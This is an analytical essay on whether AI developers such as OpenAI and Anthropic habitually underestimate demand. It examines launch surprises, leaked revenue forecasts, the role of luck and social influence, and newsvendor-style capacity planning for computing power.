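Neither the 30 million nor the 100 million figure can be expressed as a multiple of OpenAI's forecast, because nobody there is known to have forecast the number of users after two months. If the company really planned to close the demo after one month, its forecast for the second month was zero, so the multiple would be undefined.

### Launches that developers said exceeded their expectations

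On 25 March 2025 OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, and people worldwide began using it to turn their photographs into pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Sulman Choudhry and Srinivas Narayanan, two of the engineering leaders responsible for it, told Orosz that the team had expected growth similar to what followed the October 2023 launch of DALL-E 3, OpenAI's earlier image generator. But 100 million people signed up in the first week, and users made 700 million images.

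This is the best-documented expectation after the ChatGPT bets, because the engineers named DALL-E 3 as the launch they were using for comparison. But there is no figure for the growth that followed DALL-E 3, so the ratio of actual to expected demand is unknown. Choudhry said the new launch was "orders of magnitude larger than anything we've seen so far". Taken literally, that means at least a hundred times larger, but people often use the phrase loosely, and he was comparing the launch with earlier ones rather than with a forecast.

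During the launch, Altman posted that the images were far more popular than OpenAI had expected, even though its expectations had been high, according to Engadget's *OpenAI delays rollout of ChatGPT's image generator to free users*. A post written within days is better evidence than a recollection from years later, although a chief executive has a reason to advertise a product's popularity. OpenAI's original schedule also supports his claim. The company had planned to release the feature to free users and paying subscribers on the same day, which would make little sense if it had expected the subscribers alone to strain its servers. It postponed the free release and began a gradual one on 27 March.

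On 31 March, Altman said that ChatGPT had gained a million users in an hour, which Fortune (2025) compared with the five days the first million took in 2022. The difference mostly reflects how large ChatGPT had become, so it doesn't show that the image generator was a much bigger surprise than ChatGPT itself. ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users by December 2024, so another million was an increase of about a third of one percent. In 2022, a million was at least 20 times what most of the staff in the Slack poll had guessed.

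The image generator also caused less disruption than the original ChatGPT had. Altman said OpenAI's GPUs were "melting", and the company temporarily limited how many images people could make (Fortune, 2025). File storage hit its limits, databases became overloaded and the sign-up system nearly failed, but the site stayed up.

OpenAI managed this partly by changing how the product worked. At first, the system had to finish each image once it had started, so it couldn't delay work until demand fell. Over a few days and nights, engineers built a version that could queue free users' requests until machines became available. The company also found more computing capacity and rewrote inefficient database queries. Free users still got their images, but waited longer for them. A developer with enough engineers and enough control over its product can therefore make a large forecasting error without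 a major crash.

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, paused new subscriptions within days of opening its model Kimi K3 to the public in mid-July 2026. In a post on 19 July, it wrote that K3 had received "far more love than we expected" and that demand over the previous 48 hours had pushed the company close to its capacity limits, according to ABC News' *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026). Moonshot gave existing subscribers priority and promised to admit new ones in batches as it added machines.

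The post is direct evidence that Moonshot underestimated demand, but it is also good advertising and contains no numbers. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, thought the most likely cause of the pause was that Moonshot had not fully anticipated K3's popularity. He also pointed out that Moonshot did not have enough chips for the surge and that K3 needs a lot of computing power to run, which might have forced a pause even with a perfect forecast.

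Moonshot's subscriptions would also not capture all of K3's uptake. The model is open, so other people can download it, study it and build on it. Companies with their own machines can run it without becoming Moonshot's customers, and any ratio of actual to expected demand based on subscriptions would leave them out.

### Shortages without a known forecast

A developer's servers can be overloaded even when it has overestimated demand. Suppose a company expects 2 million users, can afford machines for only 1 million and gets 1.5 million. Its service breaks down, but its forecast ratio (actual users divided by expected users) is 0.75. A more cautious company expects 1 million users, prepares for 3 million and gets 2 million. Its ratio is 2, but outsiders notice nothing wrong. Counting overloaded launches as underestimates would wrongly include the first company and miss the second.

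The overload of DeepSeek's chatbot app is hard to interpret. The Chinese company's app reached the top of Apple's chart of free apps in the US in January 2025, and its success shook world markets. DeepSeek temporarily limited new registrations, but it blamed large-scale malicious attacks on its services. A rush of new users can also overload a service, so the limit doesn't show how much of the strain came from real demand. DeepSeek's own forecast, if it had one, is not public. The market reaction shows that the app's success surprised investors, but not whether it surprised DeepSeek.

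OpenAI had paused subscriptions once before. According to Osmonbekov, it stopped selling ChatGPT Plus, its $20-a-month plan, after its first developer conference in November 2023, and Altman wrote that the surge in usage had exceeded the company's capacity. Altman did not say how much usage OpenAI had expected.

The evidence that demand exceeded expectations is thinner for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI announced the model in June 2026, gave a limited group of partners access while US officials reviewed its capabilities, and released it to the public on 9 July. Five days later, Altman wrote that its growth was "insane" and that users might soon see some "hiccups", according to International Business Times' *Sam Altman Says Demand For ChatGPT's New Sol Model is Surging* (2026). He identified no outage and praised the staff who ran the model for keeping up with demand. Extraordinary growth can still match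 a forecast, so Sol is a weak example of surprise demand.

More evidence is available for GPT-6 Astra. On 9 September 2026, six days after the launch, Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's head of product, called demand "unprecedented" and warned that the company might have to pause new Pro subscriptions. The next day, OpenAI stopped selling the $200 plan, which he said put the most strain on its systems. Existing subscribers kept their access, and new customers could still buy a $100 plan or a cheaper one.

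OpenAI seems to have expected heavy demand, since it let in only a few business customers at first to gain time to add capacity. Other evidence suggests that it still underestimated demand. Sottiaux wrote that he had never seen anything like it, even though the company had been through very steep growth before. OpenAI had also loosened the usage limits on Codex, its coding tool, only the month before, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI призупиняє підписки Pro через попит на Astra*. If it had foreseen a severe shortage, it would have had good reason to save that capacity.

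Timing may also partly explain the shortage. OpenAI had arranged for large amounts of new computing capacity to start arriving in the second half of 2026, so it may have launched Astra knowing it would have a difficult few weeks before enough of that capacity was ready. The company disclosed neither its forecast nor how many people were signing up each day, so the ratio of actual to expected demand is unknown. "Unprecedented" compares demand with the past, and a company that has grown for years will often set a new record without exceeding its own forecast.

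OpenAI planned to resume sales of the $200 plan, in a revised form, on 30 September. *ChatGPT's $200 Pro plan is finally coming back* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the new version included about half the previous allowance, measured at the prices OpenAI charges software developers. OpenAI said that cheaper models and the removal of a five-hour usage cap should make up for the difference. If subscribers used their full allowance under both versions, the same machines could serve roughly twice as many of them, before counting any savings from the cheaper models. Even a complete count of subscribers would therefore be a poor measure of how much demand Astra created, because subscriptions bought in early September and in October allowed different amounts of use.

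## Are developers biased low, or do we remember only the hits?

OpenAI ran short of capacity for ChatGPT in 2022, for new subscriptions in 2023, for its image generator in 2025 and for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Anthropic and Moonshot ran short as well. A company whose forecasts were right on average should sometimes have overestimated demand, and one that had already run short should have allowed for that the next time. These developers therefore seem to habitually underestimate demand.

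These surprise hits could also be luck. AI companies have released many products and features since 2022, and journalists write about the ones that overload their servers. If forecasts are right on average but often far off, some launches will exceed them by a wide margin every year.

### How large a surprise luck can produce

Suppose developers make 20 launches and their forecasts are unbiased, but the errors have a standard deviation of a factor of five. That is, the logarithm of actual demand divided by forecast demand follows a bell curve centred on zero, and demand for about two-thirds of launches falls between a fifth of the forecast and five times the forecast.

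The largest of 20 draws from a standard bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the middle. Each standard deviation here is a factor of five, and five to the power of 1.87 is about 20, so the most successful launch would typically beat its forecast 20-fold. The next two would beat theirs about 10-fold and 6-fold. Someone who heard only about those three would conclude that developers underestimate demand by a factor of about ten, even though about half of the launches fell short and the worst reached a twentieth of its forecast.

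The result depends on how wide the errors are and how many launches there were. The table gives the typical forecast ratio of the most successful launch when forecasts are unbiased:

| Standard deviation of the errors | Best of 20 launches | Best of 100 launches |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Factor of 3 | 7.8 | 16 |
| Factor of 5 | 20 | 57 |

ChatGPT had 20 to 100 times as many users in its first days as most of OpenAI's staff had guessed. If forecasting errors follow a bell curve on a log scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of five, the chance that at least one of 20 unbiased forecasts is too low by a factor of 20 or more is a little under half. For a factor of 100 or more, it is about 4% with 20 launches and about 19% with 100. ChatGPT alone is therefore weak evidence of bias if errors are usually that large. If a factor of 2.5 is more typical, as Kahn's survey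 roughly suggests for new-to-the-world products, even a 20-fold surprise would occur in only about 1% of sets of 20 launches. But a bell curve probably makes extreme surprises look rarer than they are. The forecast of 900,000 American mobile-phone users was too low by a factor of 121, which would be almost impossible if errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of a factor of 2.5.

If luck is the whole explanation, there should be about as many large shortfalls as large successes.

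### Releases that fell short

Many AI products have disappointed, but few of them had a public forecast. Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, in November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT. It withdrew the public demo after three days because scientists had shown that the model wrote fluent nonsense. Galactica often appears on lists of AI flops, but it is poor evidence about demand forecasts, because Meta published no estimate of how many people would use it and did not close the demo for lack of users.

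OpenAI opened the GPT Store, a marketplace for customised versions of ChatGPT, in January 2024. It announced that users had already built 3 million of them, a figure that measures supply rather than use. Commentators had compared the store to Apple's App Store, and it never came close to being as important. But OpenAI had not made that comparison, and it gave no forecast to check against the result.

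A count of surprises would list OpenAI's Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated videos, as a success after its first week but as a failure after its first year. OpenAI launched the app by invitation only on 30 September 2025, and Bill Peebles, who led the project, said it passed a million downloads in under five days, faster than ChatGPT had. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the app.

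Microsoft's sales targets are a better test because they were numerical, although a sales target is not quite a forecast. The technology news site The Information reported in December 2025 that some of the company's sales units had lowered their growth targets for AI products. In one American unit, managers had asked salespeople to increase customers' spending on Foundry, a service for building AI applications, by 50%, and fewer than a fifth of them did. Many retellings wrongly said the product was Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Microsoft denied that it had lowered its overall sales quotas for AI.

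Unused capacity is another sign that a forecast was too high. Anthropic could rent the Colossus 1 data centre in May 2026 because xAI had built more capacity there than users of its chatbot, Grok, ever needed, according to VentureBeat. The prospectus of SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, puts Anthropic's payments at $1.25 billion a month for capacity at Colossus 1 and a second site, as Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes. But xAI may have wanted some of those chips for training rather than for Grok's users, so we can't infer a forecast ratio from the size of the deal.

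This case came to light only because a rival rented the machines. A developer with too few machines has to turn customers away, and they complain in public, but one with spare machines can use them for research without outsiders finding out. Products that reach a twentieth of their forecast must be even harder to spot, since a company can cancel them without revealing the forecast. So a twentyfold shortfall, the reverse of ChatGPT, may have happened even though none is well known.

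### Annual revenue plans

Revenue plans are a fairer test of bias than launches because a company makes one every year and compares it with the result, whether or not it has a hit. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their plans, but journalists have obtained parts of them, usually when the companies were raising money.

Reuters reported in December 2022 that OpenAI expected revenue of $200 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024. Its run-rate revenue was reportedly $1.3 billion in October 2023 and $1.6 billion in December. Even at October's pace, OpenAI would have taken in $325 million in the last three months of 2023, more than one and a half times its forecast for the whole year. Its 2024 revenue was about $3.7 billion, or 3.7 times the forecast.

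OpenAI's later forecasts were much closer. In September 2024 The New York Times reported that the company expected $11.6 billion in revenue in 2025, and by March 2025 Bloomberg was reporting a forecast of $12.7 billion. Cape Fear Advisors cite accounts, which the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, that show audited 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion. That was 1.13 times the first forecast and 1.03 times the second.

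Whether 2026 counts as a success or a failure depends on which forecast one uses. Bloomberg's report also gave a forecast of $29.4 billion for 2026. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly 50% more than in the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which implies about $6.7 billion for the second quarter. Its run-rate revenue at the end of November was roughly $50 billion, which would mean another $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter. Those three quarters add up to about $29 billion, almost the entire forecast. Even if the first quarter was no better than an average quarter of 2025, the ratio of actual to forecast revenue for the year would be about 1.1.

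But OpenAI had since come to expect more. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's run-rate revenue at the end of November was about 20% below its internal expectation for the fourth quarter, and no higher than two months before. That is a ratio of 0.8 and implies that OpenAI had expected a run-rate of about $62 billion. The Journal put at least part of the blame on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, the successor to Astra. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 only in November, so its reception cannot explain why revenue had stopped growing in October.

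The figures come from anonymous sources, and OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its run-rate. Still, OpenAI had already fallen short earlier in the year. The Wall Street Journal reported in April that OpenAI missed several monthly revenue targets in early 2026, and the company had already reached its goal of a billion weekly ChatGPT users about seven months late.

Anthropic's forecasts have mostly been too low, and the most recent error is the largest. Reuters reported in December 2023 that the company expected its run-rate revenue to exceed $850 million by the end of 2024. A few months earlier, it had told investors to expect $500 million. The actual figure was $1 billion, according to VentureBeat.

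TechCrunch reported that Anthropic projected revenue of $2.2 billion for 2025. According to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* (Ehsan, 2026), the company's share prospectus puts revenue for the third quarter alone at $1.38 billion. Sales were still climbing steeply at the end of the year, so the second half must have brought in at least $2.7 billion.

In October 2025 Reuters reported that Anthropic was aiming for run-rate revenue of $20 billion by the end of 2026 in its base case and $26 billion in its best case. Anthropic passed $30 billion in April 2026 and reached about $81 billion by the end of October, about three times its best case with two months left in the year.

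| Forecast | When it was made or reported | Result | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 revenue: $200 million | December 2022 | Over $300 million in the last quarter alone | Above 1.6 |
| OpenAI, 2024 revenue: $1 billion | December 2022 | About $3.7 billion | 3.7 |
| OpenAI, 2025 revenue: $11.6 billion | September 2024 | $13.07 billion | 1.1 |
| OpenAI, 2026 revenue: $29.4 billion | March 2025 | On course for at least $32 billion | At least 1.1 |
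| OpenAI, run-rate in late 2026: about $62 billion | Unknown | About $50 billion | 0.8 |
| Anthropic, run-rate at the end of 2024: $850 million | December 2023 | $1 billion | 1.2 |
| Anthropic, 2025 revenue: $2.2 billion | Early 2025 | At least $2.7 billion in the second half alone | Above 1.2 |
| Anthropic, run-rate at the end of 2026: $20 billion | October 2025 | $81 billion by the end of October | At least 4 |

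Seven of the eight ratios are above 1, and the median is at least 1.2. If each forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low, and the errors were independent, seven or more out of eight would be too low only about 4% of the time. (The errors are not independent, which weakens this considerably.)

The worst of these company-wide forecasts was off by a factor of about four, far less than the factor of 20 to 100 for ChatGPT's first week. Forecasts for a whole company should be more accurate than forecasts for a single product, because overestimates for some products partly cancel out underestimates for others.

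These forecasts may also be a skewed sample of what the companies believed. A start-up raising money has a reason to promise investors a lot, but also a reason to promise only what it is sure to deliver. Two of Anthropic's own forecasts for 2026 were far apart.

### Anthropic's plan for tenfold growth

Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, so the 2026 goal that Reuters reported, $20 billion to $26 billion, meant two- to threefold growth. Yet Amodei said in May that the company had tried to plan for tenfold growth. According to VentureBeat's figures, Anthropic's run-rate rose from $87 million in January 2024 to $1 billion that December, then grew ninefold in 2025. Extending that trend would have given roughly tenfold growth in 2026, while the reported goal implied an abrupt slowdown.

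Anthropic grew at an annualized rate of eightyfold in the first quarter, and VentureBeat concluded in a chart caption that the company had outstripped its forecasts "by a factor of eight". Over the quarter itself, however, Anthropic exceeded its plan by a factor of only about 1.7.

The later months of 2026 bring the plan closer still to the result. If Anthropic had grown at a steady tenfold pace from $9 billion, its run-rate would have followed the path in the second column:

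| Date in 2026 | Run-rate on the tenfold path | Actual run-rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | $16–19 billion | $30 billion | 1.5–1.9 |
| End of September | $51 billion | About $71 billion | 1.4 |
| End of October | $61 billion | About $81 billion | 1.3 |

The gap narrowed because growth fell below the planned pace. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 144% in the second quarter but by only 47% in the third, according to its prospectus (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). At 47% a quarter, revenue grows about 4.6-fold a year, and tenfold growth would have required 78% a quarter.

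Lower prices explain only a little of the slowdown. According to Nolan, price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue growth between the two quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52%, still well short of the plan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also points to the unpopularity of several Anthropic models, the quality of OpenAI's Astra and a possible summer lull. He expected growth to recover in the fourth quarter.

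Growth recovered somewhat in October, when run-rate revenue rose by about 14% in a month. Anthropic would need to grow another 11% over November and December combined to finish the year at $90 billion, exactly ten times its starting level. At October's pace, it would finish at about $105 billion, and the plan would have been too low by a factor of 1.2. Anthropic's prospectus warns that growth will slow, perhaps sharply, and Ehsan points out that one strong month can inflate the run-rate. But ordinary accounting revenue grew by a similar multiple, reaching $16.96 billion in the third quarter, about 12 times the figure a year before.

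A plan that seemed wrong by a factor of eight in May therefore looks likely to be off by about a fifth over the full year. Anthropic may have misjudged the timing of the growth more than its size.

The error is more serious than it sounds. Anthropic was short of computing power for part of the year, so the true ratios are probably higher than those in the table. The shortage was also expensive. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributes the loss mainly to buying computing power on short-term contracts, which costs much more than reserving capacity years ahead.

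### How outsiders did

If developers were especially prone to underestimating demand for their own products, outsiders should have made better forecasts. The limited evidence suggests they did no better.

At the start of 2025 AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked several hundred people to forecast AI progress over the coming year. One question asked for the combined run-rate revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was around $16 billion. The result was about $30 billion, roughly 1.9 times the forecast, including about $20 billion from OpenAI and $9 billion from Anthropic. The respondents were much closer on how well AI models would score on tests of ability, so their main error was underestimating how much people would pay for the models.

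OpenAI's own forecast for the same year was too low by a factor of only 1.1. The comparison is not quite fair to the outsiders, because they were predicting run-rate revenue at the end of a fast-growing year, which is harder to predict than revenue over the whole year, and their forecast also covered Anthropic, which grew faster than OpenAI. Still, the comparison doesn't support the idea that insiders were unusually prone to underestimate demand.

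The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has a longer record on what AI can do than on how many people use it. In its 2022 tournament, AI specialists put the chance of an AI system performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6%, and forecasters with strong track records put it at 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. One unlikely event proves little about anyone's judgement, but people who underestimate how good a product will be are also likely to underestimate how many people will want it.

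The institute's newer expert panel does forecast use, but nobody can score its 2030 forecast yet. The panel's median member expected AI to assist with about 18% of U.S. working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024.

### One surprise counted several times

The outsiders' errors suggest a simpler explanation for the pattern in the revenue plans. Spending on AI grew faster between 2023 and 2026 than almost anyone expected, and every forecast made before the growth was obvious came out too low. Because the same growth affected all eight forecasts in the table, they are closer to one or two independent tests of the developers' judgement than to eight. If spending on AI had collapsed in 2024, the same table might have been full of ratios below 1, and developers would have seemed too optimistic.

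One developer's underestimate of demand can also offset a rival's overestimate. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI was recovering from slower growth, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, just as Anthropic's growth fell. If some customers moved from Anthropic to OpenAI because they preferred Astra, that shift partly explains both OpenAI's surprise and Anthropic's slowdown, and total demand for AI may not have surprised anybody.

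On this evidence, AI developers probably underestimated their revenue more often than they overestimated it, at least when they looked a year or more ahead. The typical error was well below a factor of two, though a few errors were around a factor of four. Whether they also underestimate demand for individual launches is much less certain, because ChatGPT is the only one with public numerical guesses. A fair test would need the forecasts for every launch, including the ones the companies abandoned.

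It seems unlikely that developers always underestimate demand. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped selling the $200 plan for its most popular model because it could not meet demand. By the end of November its revenue was 20% below what it had expected, so its forecasts were not always too low.

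## Why do developers get demand wrong?

Most of OpenAI's staff guessed that ChatGPT would attract a small fraction of the users it got, even though they had worked on it for months. Luck may explain part of that error, but people who worked on the launch and researchers who study markets have also proposed causes that could affect other releases. Some of these would make forecasts too low on average. Others would make forecasts too high in some cases and too low in others, or would leave a company short of computing power even if its forecast was right.

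| Proposed cause | Error it should produce |
|---|---|
| Staff judge a product by its technical advance | Too low for easier versions of old technology, too high for impressive technology that few people need |
| Earlier products of the same kind disappointed | Too low for the first success, perhaps too high for its imitators |
| Popularity feeds on itself | Large errors in both directions |
| Nobody can list a product's uses in advance | Too low, if the forecaster adds up the known uses |
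| Unused capacity costs more than a shortage | Shortages, even with an unbiased forecast |
| Companies publish cautious forecasts on purpose | Published forecasts too low, private ones not |
| Full servers hide unmet demand | Too low for as long as the shortage lasts |

### Judging a product by its technology

ChatGPT was a small technical advance. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four people who had worked on it. Jan Leike said the same basic models had been available for almost a year through OpenAI's API, which lets programmers use a model in their own software. John Schulman said those models didn't differ substantially from ChatGPT on standard tests of ability. OpenAI had added a chat window and some training on conversations, which made the model better at working out what people wanted. Liam Fedus said the team therefore didn't want to oversell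 it.

The API also gave OpenAI a reason to expect little demand for ChatGPT. In 2022 the company was on course for just under $30 million in revenue from all its products, according to documents described in *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Jeremy Kahn, 2023). Anyone who assumed that ChatGPT would appeal to much the same people as the API would have underestimated demand.

Staff were also comparing ChatGPT with GPT-4, which had finished training in about August 2022 but which the public had never seen. Brockman told Stratechery that whenever staff get a new model, they see only flaws in the previous one and cannot imagine anyone wanting it. He called the popularity of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, "my prediction error". Soon after the launch, he had told Forbes, "None of us were that enamored by it" (quoted by Willison). Most of the public had never used a good chatbot, so they had nothing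 better to compare ChatGPT with.

Accounts of the tests before the launch conflict. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had to pay about 200 people to try the chatbot, and he told Jeremy Kahn that testers had not taken to it as the company had hoped. But Schulman told Heaven that testers had liked it, and Fedus said that their reactions had given the team some confidence. Brockman later partly reconciled these versions by saying that people close to the details could see signs that users wanted the product, but that it didn't look that way to people further from the work. Yet even Schulman, who was close to the details and knew that testers liked ChatGPT, expected only a modest following. A few hundred happy testers can show that a product is good, but not whether a hundred thousand or a hundred million people will want it.

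Ease of use is partly an after-the-fact explanation for ChatGPT's popularity. Leike told Heaven that the team did not know why ChatGPT was spreading. It was free as well as easy to use, and OpenAI did not run a comparison that would separate the two effects, such as charging some users for the same chat window.

People who overrate technical advances probably also expect too much of technically impressive products. Schnaars blamed infatuation with technology for forecasts that were far too high, such as those for the Picturephone. So this cause would produce low forecasts only for products that make existing technology easier to use. It fits ChatGPT well, but it can't explain the shortage in September 2026, when OpenAI ran out of capacity for GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced model.

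### The poor record of earlier chatbots

Fedus told Heaven that expectations were also low because so many people had already tried to build a general-purpose chatbot. Forecasters often advise starting from the record of similar past cases, called a reference class, before considering what is special about the new case. OpenAI's own recent experience was also discouraging. The expert chatbots it tried to build in 2022 ran into trouble, partly because it lacked the right training data. Brockman told Jeremy Kahn that releasing the general chatbot instead was almost a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt.

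A guess based on such a record can be sensible even if the outcome is a shock. Suppose that 19 chatbots out of 20 attract 20,000 users in their first week and the other one attracts a million. The most likely number is 20,000, and anyone who guesses it will be right 95% of the time, but the average is 69,000. A company deciding how many servers to rent needs to know about the one-in-twenty chance of a million, which a betting pool among colleagues doesn't show.

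Altman said in January 2023 that he would have expected about a tenth of the response ChatGPT got. For the first million users, that would mean 100,000, which is more than most of his staff had guessed. But he said this six weeks after the launch, and he was talking about hype as much as users.

The reference class changed as soon as ChatGPT succeeded. A company launching a chatbot in 2023 would naturally compare it with ChatGPT, the most popular one in the world, and might well overestimate demand. xAI, for example, ended up with more computing capacity than Grok's users needed. Disappointing predecessors could therefore make forecasters underestimate demand for the first hit of its kind, but the effect shouldn't last.

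A successful predecessor can also lead forecasters to guess too low. The team behind ChatGPT's 2025 image generator expected it to grow like DALL-E 3, a successful earlier OpenAI product, but it grew far more. Relying on a single comparison may have been a bigger mistake than pessimism.

### Popularity that feeds on itself

Schulman remembered his Twitter feed filling with screenshots of ChatGPT in the days after its release. When people start using a product because others have, a little early luck can make a large difference to how many users it gets. It is hard to measure how much luck mattered in a real launch, because each product launches only once.

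In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got round this by launching the same products many times. Their experiment, known as Music Lab, was a website that offered 48 songs by unknown bands. Its 14,341 participants, who came mostly from a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download the songs.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into two conditions. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers split this second set into eight groups, which they called "worlds". Every song started with no downloads in every world, and participants saw only the counts from their own. The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second,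 people who saw the counts also saw the songs ranked from most to least downloaded.

A song's share of downloads varied between the eight worlds by more than chance differences between the participants could explain, so the quality of the songs was not the only thing that determined their success. When the researchers repeatedly split the people who had chosen independently into two random halves, a song's share differed less between the halves than it did between worlds. Downloads were also more concentrated on the popular songs in every world than among the independent listeners. Both the variation between worlds and this concentration were greater when the songs were ranked.

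Quality still affected how well a song did. Salganik and colleagues measured quality by a song's popularity among people who could not see the download counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs also had the least predictable market shares. Similarly, the developer of a very good AI model may be confident of a large audience but have little idea how large.

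A simple mathematical model, the Pólya urn, shows how unpredictable such a market can be. Two identical products start with one user each, and each new user picks a product with probability equal to its current share of users. The first product's long-run share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. The best forecast is 50%, and half the time it will be wrong by more than 25 percentage points. More research into the products would not improve the forecast, because they are identical.

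Salganik and colleagues suspected that experts fail to predict hits for this reason, rather than because they are incompetent. They also noted that success looks predictable afterwards. Within any one world, listeners seem to agree about which songs are good, and someone who saw only that world could easily explain why its most popular songs succeeded. Explanations of ChatGPT's success may partly reflect the same illusion.

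Music Lab differed from the AI market in several ways. Its participants could visit only once and could not discuss the songs, so the researchers expected social influence to be much stronger in real markets. But someone who tries a chatbot because of a friend's screenshot soon finds out whether it is useful, which should limit how much a mediocre product can gain from popularity alone.

The experiment also measured shares of downloads, which always add up to 100%. If one song does better than expected, others must do worse, and the surprises average out to zero. Social influence of this kind can explain why developers make large errors, but not why they would mostly underestimate demand, or why spending on AI as a whole exceeded most forecasts between 2023 and 2026.

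In the Bass model, imitation affects both how fast a product spreads through its market and which product people choose. A forecaster who overestimates or underestimates imitation will therefore make the same error about first-year demand.

### Uses that nobody listed

Start-up founders are often told to begin with a problem to solve. Brockman said in 2023 that OpenAI ignored that rule (Mollman 2023, *OpenAI ignored the 'have a problem to solve' rule*). If a product solves one problem, a forecaster can estimate how many people have the problem and what they would pay to solve it, but a general-purpose chatbot has no single problem to start from.

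The people who tested ChatGPT before its release were not sure what they were supposed to talk to it about, Brockman told Jeremy Kahn. Within 24 hours of the launch, though, a software engineer had used it to debug code, a food blogger had asked for a recipe, a dermatologist had asked medical questions and students had given it their homework. In February 2023, Altman was using ChatGPT to avoid reading whole articles and found it "Way more useful than I would have thought", according to the headline of Mollman (2023), *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman loves that ChatGPT means he doesn’t have to*.

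A forecaster who adds up the demand for each known use will leave out the uses nobody has thought of. If the list has ten of an eventual thirty uses, the total will be too low even if all ten estimates are right. This could happen again with each new ability. Brockman told Stratechery that earlier models could work with a piece of software only if somebody had built a connection to it, while Astra can use the screen, keyboard and mouse as a person does. People can therefore try Astra on almost any computer task, and OpenAI could not have checked in advance which ones they would give it.

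But the ten estimates may be wrong. OpenAI tried to start from known uses with its expert chatbots, and they failed. Overestimates for the uses on a list can also offset demand from uses missing from it. When OpenAI's staff guessed how ChatGPT would do, they were betting on a total, and there is no sign that they counted uses to reach it.

Many products that could in principle do anything attract few users, which is why founders hear the rule. OpenAI's GPT Store, for example, never became very important despite its 3 million customised chatbots. Unlisted uses are a good reason to allow for a small chance of an enormous market, but not to raise the central forecast for every general-purpose product.

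### Planning for less than the expected demand

A company can run short of capacity by choice. Economists study this choice with the newsvendor problem, in which a newspaper seller has to order the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. The seller loses the profit on each sale missed because the papers ran out, and the purchase price of each paper left unsold.

One more unit of capacity pays off if demand turns out to be above the plan, and goes to waste if it doesn't. The company should therefore add capacity until the expected gain from one more unit equals the expected loss:

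P(demand > plan) × shortage cost = P(demand ≤ plan) × surplus cost.

Both costs are per unit. The two probabilities add up to 1, so this rearranges to

P(demand ≤ plan) = shortage cost ÷ (shortage cost + surplus cost).

The best plan is to buy enough computing power to meet demand at the percentile of the forecast equal to this fraction. Suppose the median forecast is 10 units and the errors follow a bell curve on a log scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of three. If a missing unit costs 4 and an unused one costs 6, the fraction is 4 ÷ (4 + 6), so the company should plan for the 40th percentile. That is about a quarter of a standard deviation below the median, or 10 × 3^(−0.25) ≈ 7.6 units.

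Demand will exceed this plan 60% of the time, and about 35% of the time it will be at least double the plan. Outsiders who see the company keep running out of capacity might conclude that it can't forecast, even though its forecasts are unbiased.

The plan is very sensitive to the two costs:

| Shortage cost : surplus cost | Planned capacity | How often demand exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 : 1 | 41 | 10% |
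| 6 : 4 | 13 | 40% |
| 5 : 5 | 10 | 50% |
| 4 : 6 | 7.6 | 60% |
| 1 : 9 | 2.4 | 90% |

Amodei believes that a large surplus of computing power would bankrupt Anthropic, as he told Patel in February 2026. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year, and two more years of tenfold growth would take it to $1 trillion by late 2027. Suppose Anthropic had ordered enough computing power for that. If the growth came a year late, revenue would be only $100 billion. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would be $250 billion. In either case, Amodei said, "then you go bankrupt". He therefore chose to buy less.

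The newsvendor rule understates this danger because it assumes a constant cost for each unused unit. A company with limited cash can afford one idle data centre, but ten might ruin it, so it has reason to plan for even less capacity than the rule implies.

Amodei seems to have described the policy more exactly at a conference in December 2025. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), he said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the tenth percentile. If he meant that Anthropic buys only enough capacity for that scenario, the newsvendor rule implies that it treats a surplus as nine times as costly as a shortage and should expect to run short nine times out of ten. But two months later he told Patel that Anthropic had bought enough to serve "pretty strong upside worlds", so in December he may have meant only that the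 company must be able to pay its bills in the low-growth scenario.

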